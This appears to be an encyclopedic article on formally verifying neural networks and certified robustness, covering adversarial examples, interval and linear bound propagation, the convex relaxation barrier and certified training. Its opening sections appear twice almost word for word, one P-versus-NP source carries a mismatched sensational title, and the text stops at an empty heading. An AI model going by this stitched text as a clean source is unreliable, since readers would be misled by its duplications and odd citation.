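# Formally verifiable machine-learning models and certified robustness, with the work at Carnegie Mellon

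## What it means to verify a learned model

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets an exact statement of what it should do. Engineers first applied it to computer hardware and conventional software. Over the past decade, researchers have extended it to machine-learning models, especially neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A learned model is verifiable when one can prove mathematically, rather than only test, how it behaves on every input in a stated set. Much of the work concerns certified robustness, which is proof that no small change to an input can change the model's output.

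### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A neural classifier is a function from a list of numbers to a list of scores. For a picture, the input numbers are the brightness values of the pixels, usually scaled between 0 and 1, and the output has one score per class (cat, truck and so on). The class with the highest score is the prediction. The network computes these scores through layers of nodes. Each node takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions match the labels on a large set of examples. Developers then measure accuracy on a separate test set.

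A network can score highly on that test set and still misclassify images that have been changed only slightly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took correctly classified images and searched for the smallest change to each that would make a network misclassify it, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. For every network they studied and every image they tried, the search produced a misclassified picture that a person could barely tell from the original. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the period, labelled a series of these pictures "ostrich". The paper called such pictures adversarial examples.

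In their experiments on handwritten digits, ordinary testing did not reveal the problem. One small network misread only 1.64% of the test digits. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero, yet random noise of almost twice that size caused no errors. Adversarial examples occupy small pockets of the input space that random sampling hardly ever hits. Some of the images built to fool one network also fooled others, including networks trained on different data, so the problem was not specific to one training run. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concluded that even classifiers with excellent test results are "not learning the true underlying concepts". Simple linear classifiers have the same weakness, so depth alone does not explain it.

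## What it means to verify a learned model

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets an exact statement of what it should do. Engineers first applied it to hardware and conventional software. Over the past decade, researchers have extended it to machine-learning models, especially neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A learned model is verifiable when its behaviour on every input in a stated set can be proved, not just tested. Much of the work concerns certified robustness, which means proof that no small change to an input can change the model's output.

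### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A neural classifier is a function from a list of numbers to a list of scores. For a picture, the input is the brightness values of the pixels, usually scaled between 0 and 1, and the output is one score per class (cat, truck and so on). The class with the highest score is the prediction. Layers of nodes connect the input to the output. Each node takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies a non-linear function, very often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights to make the predictions match the labels on a large set of examples. Developers then measure accuracy on a separate test set.

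A network can be highly accurate on that test set and still misclassify slightly altered images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took correctly classified images and searched for the smallest change that would move each one into a wrong class while keeping every pixel within its valid range. Finding the smallest change exactly is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. For every network they studied and every image they tried, the search produced a misclassified image that a person could barely tell from the original. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the period, labelled a series of these images "ostrich". They called such images adversarial examples.

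Their results on handwritten digits show that ordinary testing reveals little about the problem. One small network misread only 1.64% of the test digits. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero, yet random noise of almost twice that size caused no errors. Adversarial examples occupy small pockets of the input space that random sampling hardly ever hits. Some images built to fool one network also fooled others, including networks trained on different data, so the problem was not specific to one training run. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness, which means depth is not the cause.

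### From "small change" to a formula

"Small" has to become exact before anyone can prove anything about it. The usual way is to choose a distance and a limit ε (epsilon), and to consider every input within ε of a given input x. That collection is the perturbation set. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single input value, which gives the set

{x′ : |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every i},

a box around x in which all the pixels may shift at once, each by at most ε. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σ(x′_i − x_i)²), and its perturbation set is a ball.

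The same ε allows very different amounts of change under the two distances. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers per image. A common limit for it is an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031, about 8 steps on a 256-step brightness scale. The images within that limit form a box around the original photograph, and a corner of the box lies about 1.7 from the photograph in ℓ2 distance. The number of distinct images in the box has more than 3,600 digits, so they cannot be checked one at a time. Closeness in pixels is exactly defined, though researchers disagree about whether it is the right thing to verify.

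Write f_j(x) for the score of class j, and let c be the class that the network predicts at x. The margin at a nearby input x′ is the score of c minus the score of its best rival:

m(x′) = f_c(x′) − max_{j≠c} f_j(x′).

The network is locally robust at x if

m(x′) > 0 for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

or, put differently, if the smallest margin anywhere in the perturbation set is positive. An attacker who tries some particular x′ learns only that the smallest margin is no larger than m(x′). A proof needs a bound from the other side, a number that the margin cannot fall below. The formula also leaves open whether c is the correct class, so a network can be robustly wrong.

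Local robustness is one example of a specification, an exact statement of the inputs considered and the outputs allowed. Other specifications don't involve adversaries. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, worked on 45 small networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One of their specifications requires the network's score for the advisory "clear of conflict" to stay at or below 1,500 whenever the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while one's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. In this system, a low score marks a good action. Before 2020, every verification tool had its own format for specifications. Most now share a standard language, VNN-LIB, which *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*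 (2026) describes as linear constraints over input and output variables.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a specification for a given network. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the specification or finds an input that violates it. Urban (2024), in *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines*, explains the difference with a shopping bill. Four items cost €2.25, €2.95, €3.65 and €5.35, for a total of €14.20. A shopper who rounds each price up to a whole euro gets €16. This method is sound, because a shopper whose rounded total fits the budget can pay. It is not complete, because a shopper with €15 could pay but the rounded total exceeds the budget. Rounding each price up to the nearest half euro takes slightly more work but gives exactly €15, which removes the false alarm. Much of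 neural network verification similarly consists of finding more precise approximations.

The proof, or the computed bound, that establishes a guarantee is the certificate.

### Four claims about one classifier

Suppose a team trains a classifier on CIFAR-10, and it correctly labels 8,500 of 10,000 photographs it has not seen, a test accuracy of 85%. This figure estimates how accurate the classifier will be on other photographs from the same source, but not on photographs that someone has deliberately altered.

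The team then attacks each of the 8,500 with its best methods, within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031, and finds adversarial examples for 3,300. The remaining 5,200 give an empirical robust accuracy of 52%. Next, a sound verifier proves local robustness for 4,000 of those, giving a certified accuracy of 40%. The other 1,200 photographs are unresolved. The attacks may have been too weak to find adversarial examples, or none may exist and the verifier's approximations were too coarse or it ran out of time. The true share is therefore between 40% and 52%, where better attacks can only lower the upper bound and better verifiers can only raise the lower one.

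Each of the 4,000 certificates covers one photograph and the images within ε of it. A new picture has no certificate until the verifier runs on it. Running the verifier is useful even if an attacker has already altered the picture. If the alteration was at most ε, the original lies inside the perturbation set of the altered version, so a certificate for the altered version guarantees that the original would have received the same label. A system can refuse to classify anything it cannot certify, but Ravi Mangal reports in *Research Statement* that he found attackers can exploit this check to make the classifier refuse far more often than it should, which drastically reduces its usefulness.

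A proof about all inputs needs a different property, because local robustness at every possible input is not a sensible goal. Wherever the regions of two classes meet, some inputs lie within ε of the border, and a small step carries them across. Katz and colleagues proposed a property that compares two copies of the network. It requires that whenever two inputs lie within a distance δ of each other, no output score differs by more than a set amount. They could prove it only for small networks. The aircraft specification above is another alternative, since it covers an entire region of flight conditions instead of the neighbourhood of one recorded encounter.

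### The defences that failed

Interest in proof grew partly because defences without proofs kept failing. Most attacks on an image classifier change the pixels in many small steps, following the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to raise the error fastest. By 2018 researchers were publishing defences that withstood such attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine of them, all accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against an attacker with full access to the network, but none came with a proof.

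Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients. Some preprocessed the input with a step that blocked the gradient. Others randomised the input, or chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded. The adversarial examples still existed, but the usual way of finding them no longer worked. When a preprocessing step blocked the gradient but left the image nearly unchanged, the three researchers ran the image through it normally, then computed the gradient as if the step did nothing. For randomised defences, they averaged gradients over many random draws.

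They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, while staying within the limits on the attacker that each defence's designers had set. Without the adversarial training that some designers had added, four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy, two fell to 5% and 9%, and the partially broken one kept 55%. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both trained the network on adversarial examples. The stronger of them held 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031, which is a respectable empirical result but does not guarantee robustness.

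Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as a one-step attack beating a many-step attack, and cautioned that the signs might not catch every case. Other researchers nevertheless began to treat the list as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argued that it was not sufficient. Athalye and colleagues pointed out that an attacker needs only one attack that works, while a defender must show that none exists. A sound certificate shows this for every attack within its perturbation set, including attacks nobody has invented yet, which no list of failed attacks can do. The 2018 study left out two other ICLR defences because they came with provable claims.

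### Why proof is hard

A network with no non-linear functions would be easy to verify. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that the problem would reduce to linear programming, which computers can do efficiently. ReLUs make verification harder because each one can be either active, passing its input on, or inactive, outputting zero. Fixing the state of every ReLU makes the problem linear again, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allow up to about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

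Katz and colleagues showed that this is not merely a clumsy way to set up the problem. They proved that asking whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear constraints on inputs and outputs is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a "yes" once somebody supplies the evidence, and an NP-complete question is at least as hard as any other in the class. Their proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The question is whether some assignment of values makes every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

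1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 otherwise. It needs a single ReLU. A network can compute it for each of n clauses and add up the results, and the output reaches n exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. Anyone who could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

The original proof had gaps. Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction must exclude values such as 0.5. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that the part meant to do this excluded nothing. They replaced it with the expression max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also repaired the other half of the proof, which shows that a "yes" answer can be checked quickly, by using the pattern of active and inactive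 ReLUs as the evidence instead of the input. The theorem still holds, even for networks with just one layer. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) contains a proof for networks that take a single number as input and have layers only four nodes wide, so the difficulty does not depend on having many inputs.

A network is robust if no input in the set breaks the specification. One adversarial image refutes robustness, and anybody can check it by running the network once. Proving a property for every input is coNP-complete, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes, so a proof of robustness may have no comparably short form.

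The theorem implies only that no complete verifier can be fast on every network unless P = NP, meaning that every question whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, reported in late November 2026 that the question was still open and that most computer scientists believe P and NP differ. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved, under a standard assumption, that adding slight random noise to every weight does not make all the hard networks easy to verify, so the difficulty does not always depend on exactly tuned weights. He added that his theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

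In trained networks, Katz and colleagues found that fixing about a tenth of the ReLUs often settled the rest. They proved the clear-of-conflict specification for 41 of the 45 aircraft networks in about 110 hours of total computing time, but the other four networks ran out of time. Proof time also depends heavily on the size of the perturbation set. For one input to one of these networks, proving local robustness took 6 seconds at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1.

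The theorem also allows two ways to make verification easier. A verifier that gives up completeness can run in polynomial time, but it may raise false alarms. Developers can also aim to train a network that is easy to verify.

The guarantees researchers have obtained include bounds on a network's outputs, exact answers from splitting into cases, limits on how fast the output can change, statistical guarantees from adding random noise, and proofs that a neural controller keeps a physical system safe. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have worked on most of these, and Zico Kolter's group there developed methods for training networks to be provably robust.

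## Bounding a network's outputs, and training it to be bounded

An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on the smallest margin in the perturbation set instead of searching for the margin itself. A positive bound proves local robustness, but a negative bound is inconclusive. To compute the bound quickly, the verifier uses a relaxation, which replaces the network's exact behaviour with a larger set of behaviours that is easier to reason about. The verifier stays sound because the larger set contains every behaviour of the network.

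A toy network with one input shows how the main relaxations differ. It computes

y = 0.25 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x, for x from −1 to 1.

When x is positive, ReLU(x) equals x and ReLU(−x) is zero. When x is negative, ReLU(x) is zero and −ReLU(−x) equals x. Either way, the two ReLU terms add up to x, the last term cancels it, and y is always 0.25. The property to prove, that y stays above 0, therefore holds by a margin of 0.25, but the fast methods in common use all fail to prove it.

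### Intervals

Interval bound propagation is the cheapest method. It records the lowest and highest value that each node can take, starting with the input, where pixel i ranges from x_i − ε to x_i + ε. A layer then computes weighted sums, Wz + b. If μ holds the midpoints of the incoming intervals and r their half-widths, the outgoing intervals have

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the table of weights with the minus signs removed. The signs drop out because each incoming value may move in whichever direction widens the result. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the method applies it to both ends of the interval. At the output, the lowest score of the predicted class minus the highest score of a rival gives a bound on the margin. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, tightened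 this last step by folding the subtraction into the final layer's weights, since both scores depend on the same nodes. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the toy network, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, and −x lies between −1 and 1. The worst combination is 0.25 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −1.75. Reaching it would require x to be both −1, so that ReLU(−x) is 1, and 1, so that −x is −1. Interval bounds treat the three terms as independent, although they all depend on the same x. In a deep network, this kind of error accumulates from layer to layer.

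### The triangle

A better relaxation keeps some of the relation between a ReLU's input z and its output a. Suppose z lies between l and u. If l is at least zero, the ReLU is always active and a = z. If u is at most zero, it is always inactive and a = 0. Neither case needs any approximation. The difficult ReLUs are the unstable ones, with l < 0 < u, whose state depends on the input. For these the triangle relaxation, which Ehlers proposed in 2017, replaces a = max(0, z) with three inequalities:

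a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last one is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together they enclose a triangle whose two lower edges are the graph of the ReLU, and it is the smallest convex shape that contains that graph.

Once the verifier has replaced every unstable ReLU with a triangle, it can find the smallest margin by solving a linear program. To draw the triangles, it first needs the limits l and u for every node. It finds them by treating each node in turn as the network's output, working forward from the first layer. Doing this precisely takes two linear programs per node, and a practical network can have millions of nodes.

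### Lines with adjustable slopes

Linear bound propagation avoids the solver. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known version, CROWN. It keeps the upper edge of the triangle but replaces the two lower edges with a single line, a ≥ αz, whose slope α can be anything from 0 to 1.

The calculation runs backwards. The margin is a weighted sum of the outputs of the last layer of ReLUs. To bound it from below, CROWN replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its lower line and each ReLU that has a negative weight with its upper line. The margin is then at least some linear function of the inputs to those ReLUs, which are themselves weighted sums of the layer before. Repeating the substitution layer by layer leads back to the pixels and gives

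m(x′) ≥ A·x′ + d for every x′ in the perturbation set,

with one coefficient in A for each pixel and a constant d. The lowest value of the right-hand side over an ℓ∞ box is A·x + d − ε(|A₁| + |A₂| + …), because the worst image moves every pixel by ε against the sign of its coefficient. For an ℓ2 ball, the length of A takes the place of the sum.

In the toy network, ReLU(−x) has a negative weight, so it gets the upper line. Its input runs from −1 to 1, which makes the line (1 − x)/2. ReLU(x) gets the lower line αx. The result is

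y ≥ 0.25 + αx − (1 − x)/2 − x = −0.25 + (α − ½)x,

and the lowest value over the range is −0.25 − |α − ½|. A slope of 0 or 1 gives −0.75. This is a full point better than intervals, because most of the dependence on x now cancels.

CROWN sets the lower line's slope to 1 when u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). On a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 nodes, Zhang and colleagues used CROWN to certify an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.00169 in about 17 seconds per image, 26% more than the 0.00134 certified with Fast-Lin. The larger distance is still less than half of one brightness step, and the guarantee covers only one randomly chosen rival class per image. CROWN also handles smooth functions such as the sigmoid, using tangent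 lines. Its running time grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width.

A small area tends to give a good bound but doesn't guarantee one. In the toy network, Fast-Lin's slope is ½, which gives a bound of −0.25 and beats CROWN's choice. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, therefore optimized the slopes instead of fixing them by rule. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so they adjusted the slopes of all unstable ReLUs by following the gradient of the bound, much as training adjusts weights. The bound is sound whenever the search stops. This method became known as α-CROWN, and in the toy network it moves the slope α towards ½ and the bound towards −0.25.

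With the same limits l and u, the best slopes give exactly the same bound as the linear program. Xu and colleagues often got tighter bounds in practice because α-CROWN also tunes the slopes that determine l and u. Verifiers built on linear programming usually take l and u from a fast method and leave them fixed. α-CROWN also runs on graphics processors, which ordinary linear programming solvers cannot fully use.

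### The convex relaxation barrier

No choice of slopes raises the toy network's lower bound above −0.25. The triangles allow x = 0 with ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(−x) = ½, which gives y = −0.25. No actual input produces this combination, but each ReLU value lies within its own triangle.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that this limit is general. They brought intervals, Fast-Lin, CROWN and several other methods into one framework, in which a verifier replaces each non-linear function separately with a convex set. No method in the framework can give a tighter bound than the linear program that uses the tightest such sets, which for ReLUs are the triangles. The paper also showed that, for ReLUs and most other common functions, even the dual of the exact problem gives the same bound as this linear program.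 The dual is a companion optimisation problem whose solutions give bounds on the original, and some researchers had hoped that relaxing it would give tighter bounds.

The theorem left open how far the fast methods were from the limit, and so whether better algorithms of the same kind were worth developing. To find out, Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs exactly for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. This took more than 22 years of processor time. The exact solutions were only slightly better than a quick bound with fixed slopes. Attacks needed distances 1.5 to 5 times as large as those the linear programs could certify. Weak attacks could explain part of that gap, but the certified error rates were also well above the exact rates from a complete verifier, so much of the looseness came from the relaxation. α-CROWN cannot beat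 the 2019 optimum either, because that optimum already uses the best limits l and u that triangles can give at every node.

Several methods get around the barrier, all by using information that separate triangles discard. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one ReLU at a time, but it treats the input z as a weighted sum of earlier nodes, each with its own limits, whereas the triangle treats z as a single number between l and u. A fast algorithm based on this tighter relaxation verified more than the best possible method subject to the barrier. The relaxation would not help with the toy network, where each ReLU has only one input.

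Another way to tighten the bound is to relax several ReLUs together. A joint constraint on the toy network's two ReLUs can express that ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, which raises the bound to the true value of 0.25. But a large network has a vast number of groups of ReLUs, and constraining them all takes a lot of computation. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) generated joint constraints only for a few ReLUs that seemed to cause the most looseness. With this method added, Marabou, an established verifier, solved 49% more problems in 17% less time. They tested it on fully connected networks for handwritten digits, so the results do not show how it performs on large image classifiers.

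Semidefinite relaxations also account for interactions between nodes. A ReLU with input z and output a satisfies a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0 exactly, but products of unknowns make a problem hard to solve. In 2018 Raghunathan and colleagues replaced each product with a new variable and required the table of these variables to be positive semidefinite, a condition that every actual table of products meets. The table has a row and a column for every node, so the computation grows quickly with the size of the network. Researchers are still looking for versions that need less computation. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) tests one on networks with up to about a million parameters, which is small for modern image classifiers.

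Splitting the problem into cases, such as positive and negative x, also gets past the barrier, but it requires computing many more bounds.

### Training with the bound

All of these methods analyze a network without changing it. In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), Wong and Kolter at Carnegie Mellon instead trained the network so that a bound that is easy to compute would be enough to prove it robust.

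As the input ranges over the perturbation set, the network's list of scores traces out a complicated, non-convex region. Triangle relaxations enclose this region in a larger convex one, the "convex outer adversarial polytope" of the paper's title. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the larger region, the network is robust. Checking this against one rival class means solving a linear program that minimises the correct class's score minus the rival's, subject to the layer equations, the triangle relaxations and the limits on the pixels.

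Training involves many passes over tens of thousands of images, so solving linear programs for each image would take far too long. Wong and Kolter instead used the dual, where every permitted solution gives a valid lower bound on the margin, even if it is not the best one. They found a formula for a good permitted solution. The formula starts at the output with a vector that has −1 for the correct class and 1 for the rival, then works backwards, multiplying by the transposed weights at each layer. At each ReLU it multiplies by 1 if the ReLU is always active, by 0 if it is always inactive, and by u/(u − l) if it is unstable. Ordinary training computes gradients with nearly the same backward pass, except that the factor at a ReLU is always 0 or 1.

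Let ν be the vector at each stage and ν₁ the one that arrives at the pixels. The bound is

margin ≥ −ν₁·x − Σ ν·b − ε‖ν₁‖₁ + Σ l·max(ν, 0),

where ‖ν₁‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in ν₁, the b are the constants that the layers add, and the last sum covers only the unstable ReLUs. The first two terms depend on the original image. The third is the most an attacker can gain by moving every pixel by ε. The last is the cost of the relaxation, and it is never positive because l is negative. In the toy network the third term vanishes and ReLU(−x) contributes −½ to the last, which takes 0.25 down to −0.25.

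Each step in computing the bound has a gradient, so the bound can be used in a training loss. For each image, Wong and Kolter computed the bound against every rival class and used these values in place of the network's scores in the usual loss. The result is never smaller than the loss on the worst image in the perturbation set, so reducing it lowers an upper limit on the loss that any attack within that set can cause.

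On MNIST, they obtained a network whose error is provably at most 5.82% under any change of up to 0.1 per pixel. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang trained networks with a semidefinite bound at about the same time. Their method, which preceded the relaxation with product variables, covered only networks with a single hidden layer and guaranteed an error of at most 35% under changes of the same size.

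Training with the bound still took a lot of computation. Computing ‖ν₁‖₁ for every node meant sending a separate vector through the network for each pixel and each unstable ReLU, so the computation grew with the square of the network's size. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) estimated these sums by sending through a fixed number of random vectors, usually 50. They drew the vectors from the Cauchy distribution, for which the median absolute value of the results estimates the sum of absolute values. The computation then grew only in proportion to the network's size. They used the estimate, which is not a guarantee, only in training and could compute the exact bound afterwards. They also extended the method to residual networks, in which some connections skip layers.

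These changes let Wong and colleagues apply the method to CIFAR-10. At an ℓ∞ distance of 2/255, or two brightness steps, their best single network had a certified accuracy of 53.9%, while the best earlier result was 20%. At 8/255, or about 0.031, their best single network had 21.8%. They reported higher figures for cascades, in which each further network handles the images that the previous ones could not certify. Those figures are not reliable guarantees, because when a later network certifies an image, an earlier network may still certify one of the image's neighbours as a different class. The cascade's answer then changes within the perturbation set.

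The single network had poor clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images), classifying 68.3% of test photographs correctly at 2/255 and 28.7% at 8/255. Wong and colleagues traced this to the term ε‖ν₁‖₁, which penalises large weights so strongly that training set many of them to zero. Extra capacity did not help, as a network with far more nodes had a certified accuracy of 16.6% at 8/255, compared with 20.8% for a small one.

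### Why loose intervals train better networks

Intervals give much looser bounds than the dual on an ordinary network, so they seemed a poor choice for training. Gowal and colleagues, a group at DeepMind, found the opposite. They took the worst scores that the intervals allow, with the correct class at its lower limit and all the others at their upper limits, and minimised

κ × (loss on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst scores).

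Training was unstable if they imposed the full requirement at once, so they started with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, and gradually lowered κ to ½ while raising ε to its target. Their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 32.0%, about ten points above the previous best single network. Because intervals take so little computation, they could also train a network with 17 million parameters, four times as many as Wong and colleagues' largest.

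This is because training can change the network until the intervals are nearly exact. The toy network is hard to bound because large terms cancel. A network with zero weights on x and on both ReLUs computes the same function, y = 0.25, and intervals bound it exactly. Training against interval bounds penalises reliance on cancellation, so it favours networks like this one. Gowal and colleagues measured certified accuracy with an exact solver, allowing ten minutes per image and counting unresolved images as failures. Their result therefore does not depend on how well an approximate verifier suits each network.

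*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) summarises two findings from other groups on why training with a tighter bound can give worse results. Jovanović and colleagues attributed the problem to tighter relaxations making the training loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. In CROWN, for example, the lower slope jumps between 0 and 1 when u passes |l|, so a minute change in a weight can change the bound abruptly. Mao and colleagues found that training with intervals makes a network's interval bounds tighter relative to its true range of outputs, while training with other relaxations does not. The tightness of a bound on a fixed network is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness in training.

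### Mixing attacks with bounds

Intervals still restrict a network heavily. Training on intervals alone, with a modern, well-tuned implementation, gives a clean accuracy of 67.5% at 2/255 and 48.5% at 8/255. Adversarial training, which uses images from an attack and no bounds, gives much higher clean accuracy, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about the resulting networks. Melis and colleagues tried to certify five adversarially trained networks, and for each one the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image.

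The two losses lie on either side of the one that matters:

loss on the attacked image ≤ loss on the worst image ≤ loss from intervals.

Attacks underestimate the worst-case loss and intervals overestimate it, so recent methods combine the two to get an estimate in between. SABR runs an attack, then computes intervals over a small box around the image the attack finds instead of over the whole perturbation set. TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest, and STAPS combines this with SABR's smaller box. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the attack loss and the interval loss.

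None of these training losses is a sound bound. With SABR, for instance, the worst image may lie outside the small box. This does not weaken the final guarantee, because a sound verifier checks the network after training, and its proof does not depend on how the weights were trained. The training loss only has to produce networks that are accurate and easy to verify.

The latest methods add distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. Both leading examples use an adversarially trained teacher. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) presents CC-Dist, in which the student imitates the teacher's internal features. In AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, the student sees an attacked image and learns to match the class probabilities that the teacher gives to the original. An interval loss, calculated on the student alone,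 keeps the student verifiable. The student needs the attacked images to become robust. At 2/255, a student trained without the intervals to match its teacher only on clean images had 30.7% accuracy under attack, compared with the teacher's 72.4%.

The interval loss needs only a small weight. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, Melis and colleagues tried weights from 0.05 down to 0.0005. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose as the weight fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but dropped sharply once the network was no longer easy to verify.

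The table below gives clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The first row shows the best single network of Wong and colleagues, and the other rows show figures that Melis and colleagues compiled or measured.

| Training method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues (2018) | 68.3 | 53.9 | 28.7 | 21.8 |
| Intervals alone | 67.5 | 56.0 | 48.5 | 35.3 |
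| SABR | 77.9 | 63.6 | 52.7 | 35.3 |
| TAPS or STAPS | 77.1 | 64.2 | 50.0 | 35.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 35.4 |
| CC-Dist (2026) | 81.6 | 64.6 | 55.1 | 35.5 |
| AD-CERT (2026) | 79.2 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| SortNet | 67.7 | 56.9 | 54.8 | 40.4 |

At 2/255, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy, 65.1%, with a clean accuracy of 79.2%. CC-Dist's certified accuracy is half a percentage point lower, but its clean accuracy is higher. Their ranking is uncertain. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings, its certified accuracy at 2/255 fell to 59.8%, though they acknowledged that more tuning might close part of the gap.

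At 8/255, SortNet leads with a certified accuracy of 40.4% and a clean accuracy of 54.8%. Its design limits how fast the outputs can change, and it does not use ReLUs. De Palma leaves this setting out of his comparison of methods for ReLU networks because such designs have long been ahead there. Among ReLU networks, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy, at 35.8%, but well-tuned intervals alone reach 35.3%, a difference of about 56 of the 10,000 test photographs. At this distance, the newer methods have mainly improved clean accuracy.

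### The cost in accuracy

The fairest way to measure how much accuracy certified training gives up is to compare networks of the same design. Melis and colleagues compared each AD-CERT student with its adversarially trained teacher, using AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, to measure empirical robust accuracy. At 2/255 the student's clean accuracy was 9.5 points lower than the teacher's, and at 8/255 it was 19.9 points lower, 53.7% against 73.6%. The students' accuracy under attack was also lower, by 4.0 and 5.3 points respectively. *On Using Certified Training Towards Empirical Robustness* (2025) concludes that the wide gap between the best empirical and certified defences has severely limited the use of certified ones.

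Part of the loss of accuracy comes from training methods rather than from provability itself. At 2/255, training with CC-Dist instead of intervals alone raised clean accuracy by 14 points and certified accuracy by almost 9. Both could not have risen if provability required a fixed loss of accuracy. The evidence is weaker at 8/255, where clean accuracy rose by less than 7 points and certified accuracy hardly changed.

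Loose certificates are no longer the main obstacle at a distance of 8/255 for networks trained with intervals. AutoAttack failed on 36.7% of the photographs for the AD-CERT network, and the verifier certified 35.8%, so a perfect verifier could certify at most 0.9 percentage points more. The more urgent need is to train networks that are robust on more images, whereas in 2019 the barrier seemed to show that better relaxations were the most urgent need.

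Larger image collections are harder still. On TinyImageNet, at a distance of just one brightness step, AD-CERT has a clean accuracy of 40.1% and a certified accuracy of 28.2%, the highest in the comparison. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* reports that networks trained to be certifiably robust in ℓ∞ distance may not be certifiably robust in ℓ2 distance, and vice versa, and that they are poor at resisting other changes, such as rotations or an altered patch. It proposes training for several kinds of change at once.

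## Exact verification by splitting into cases

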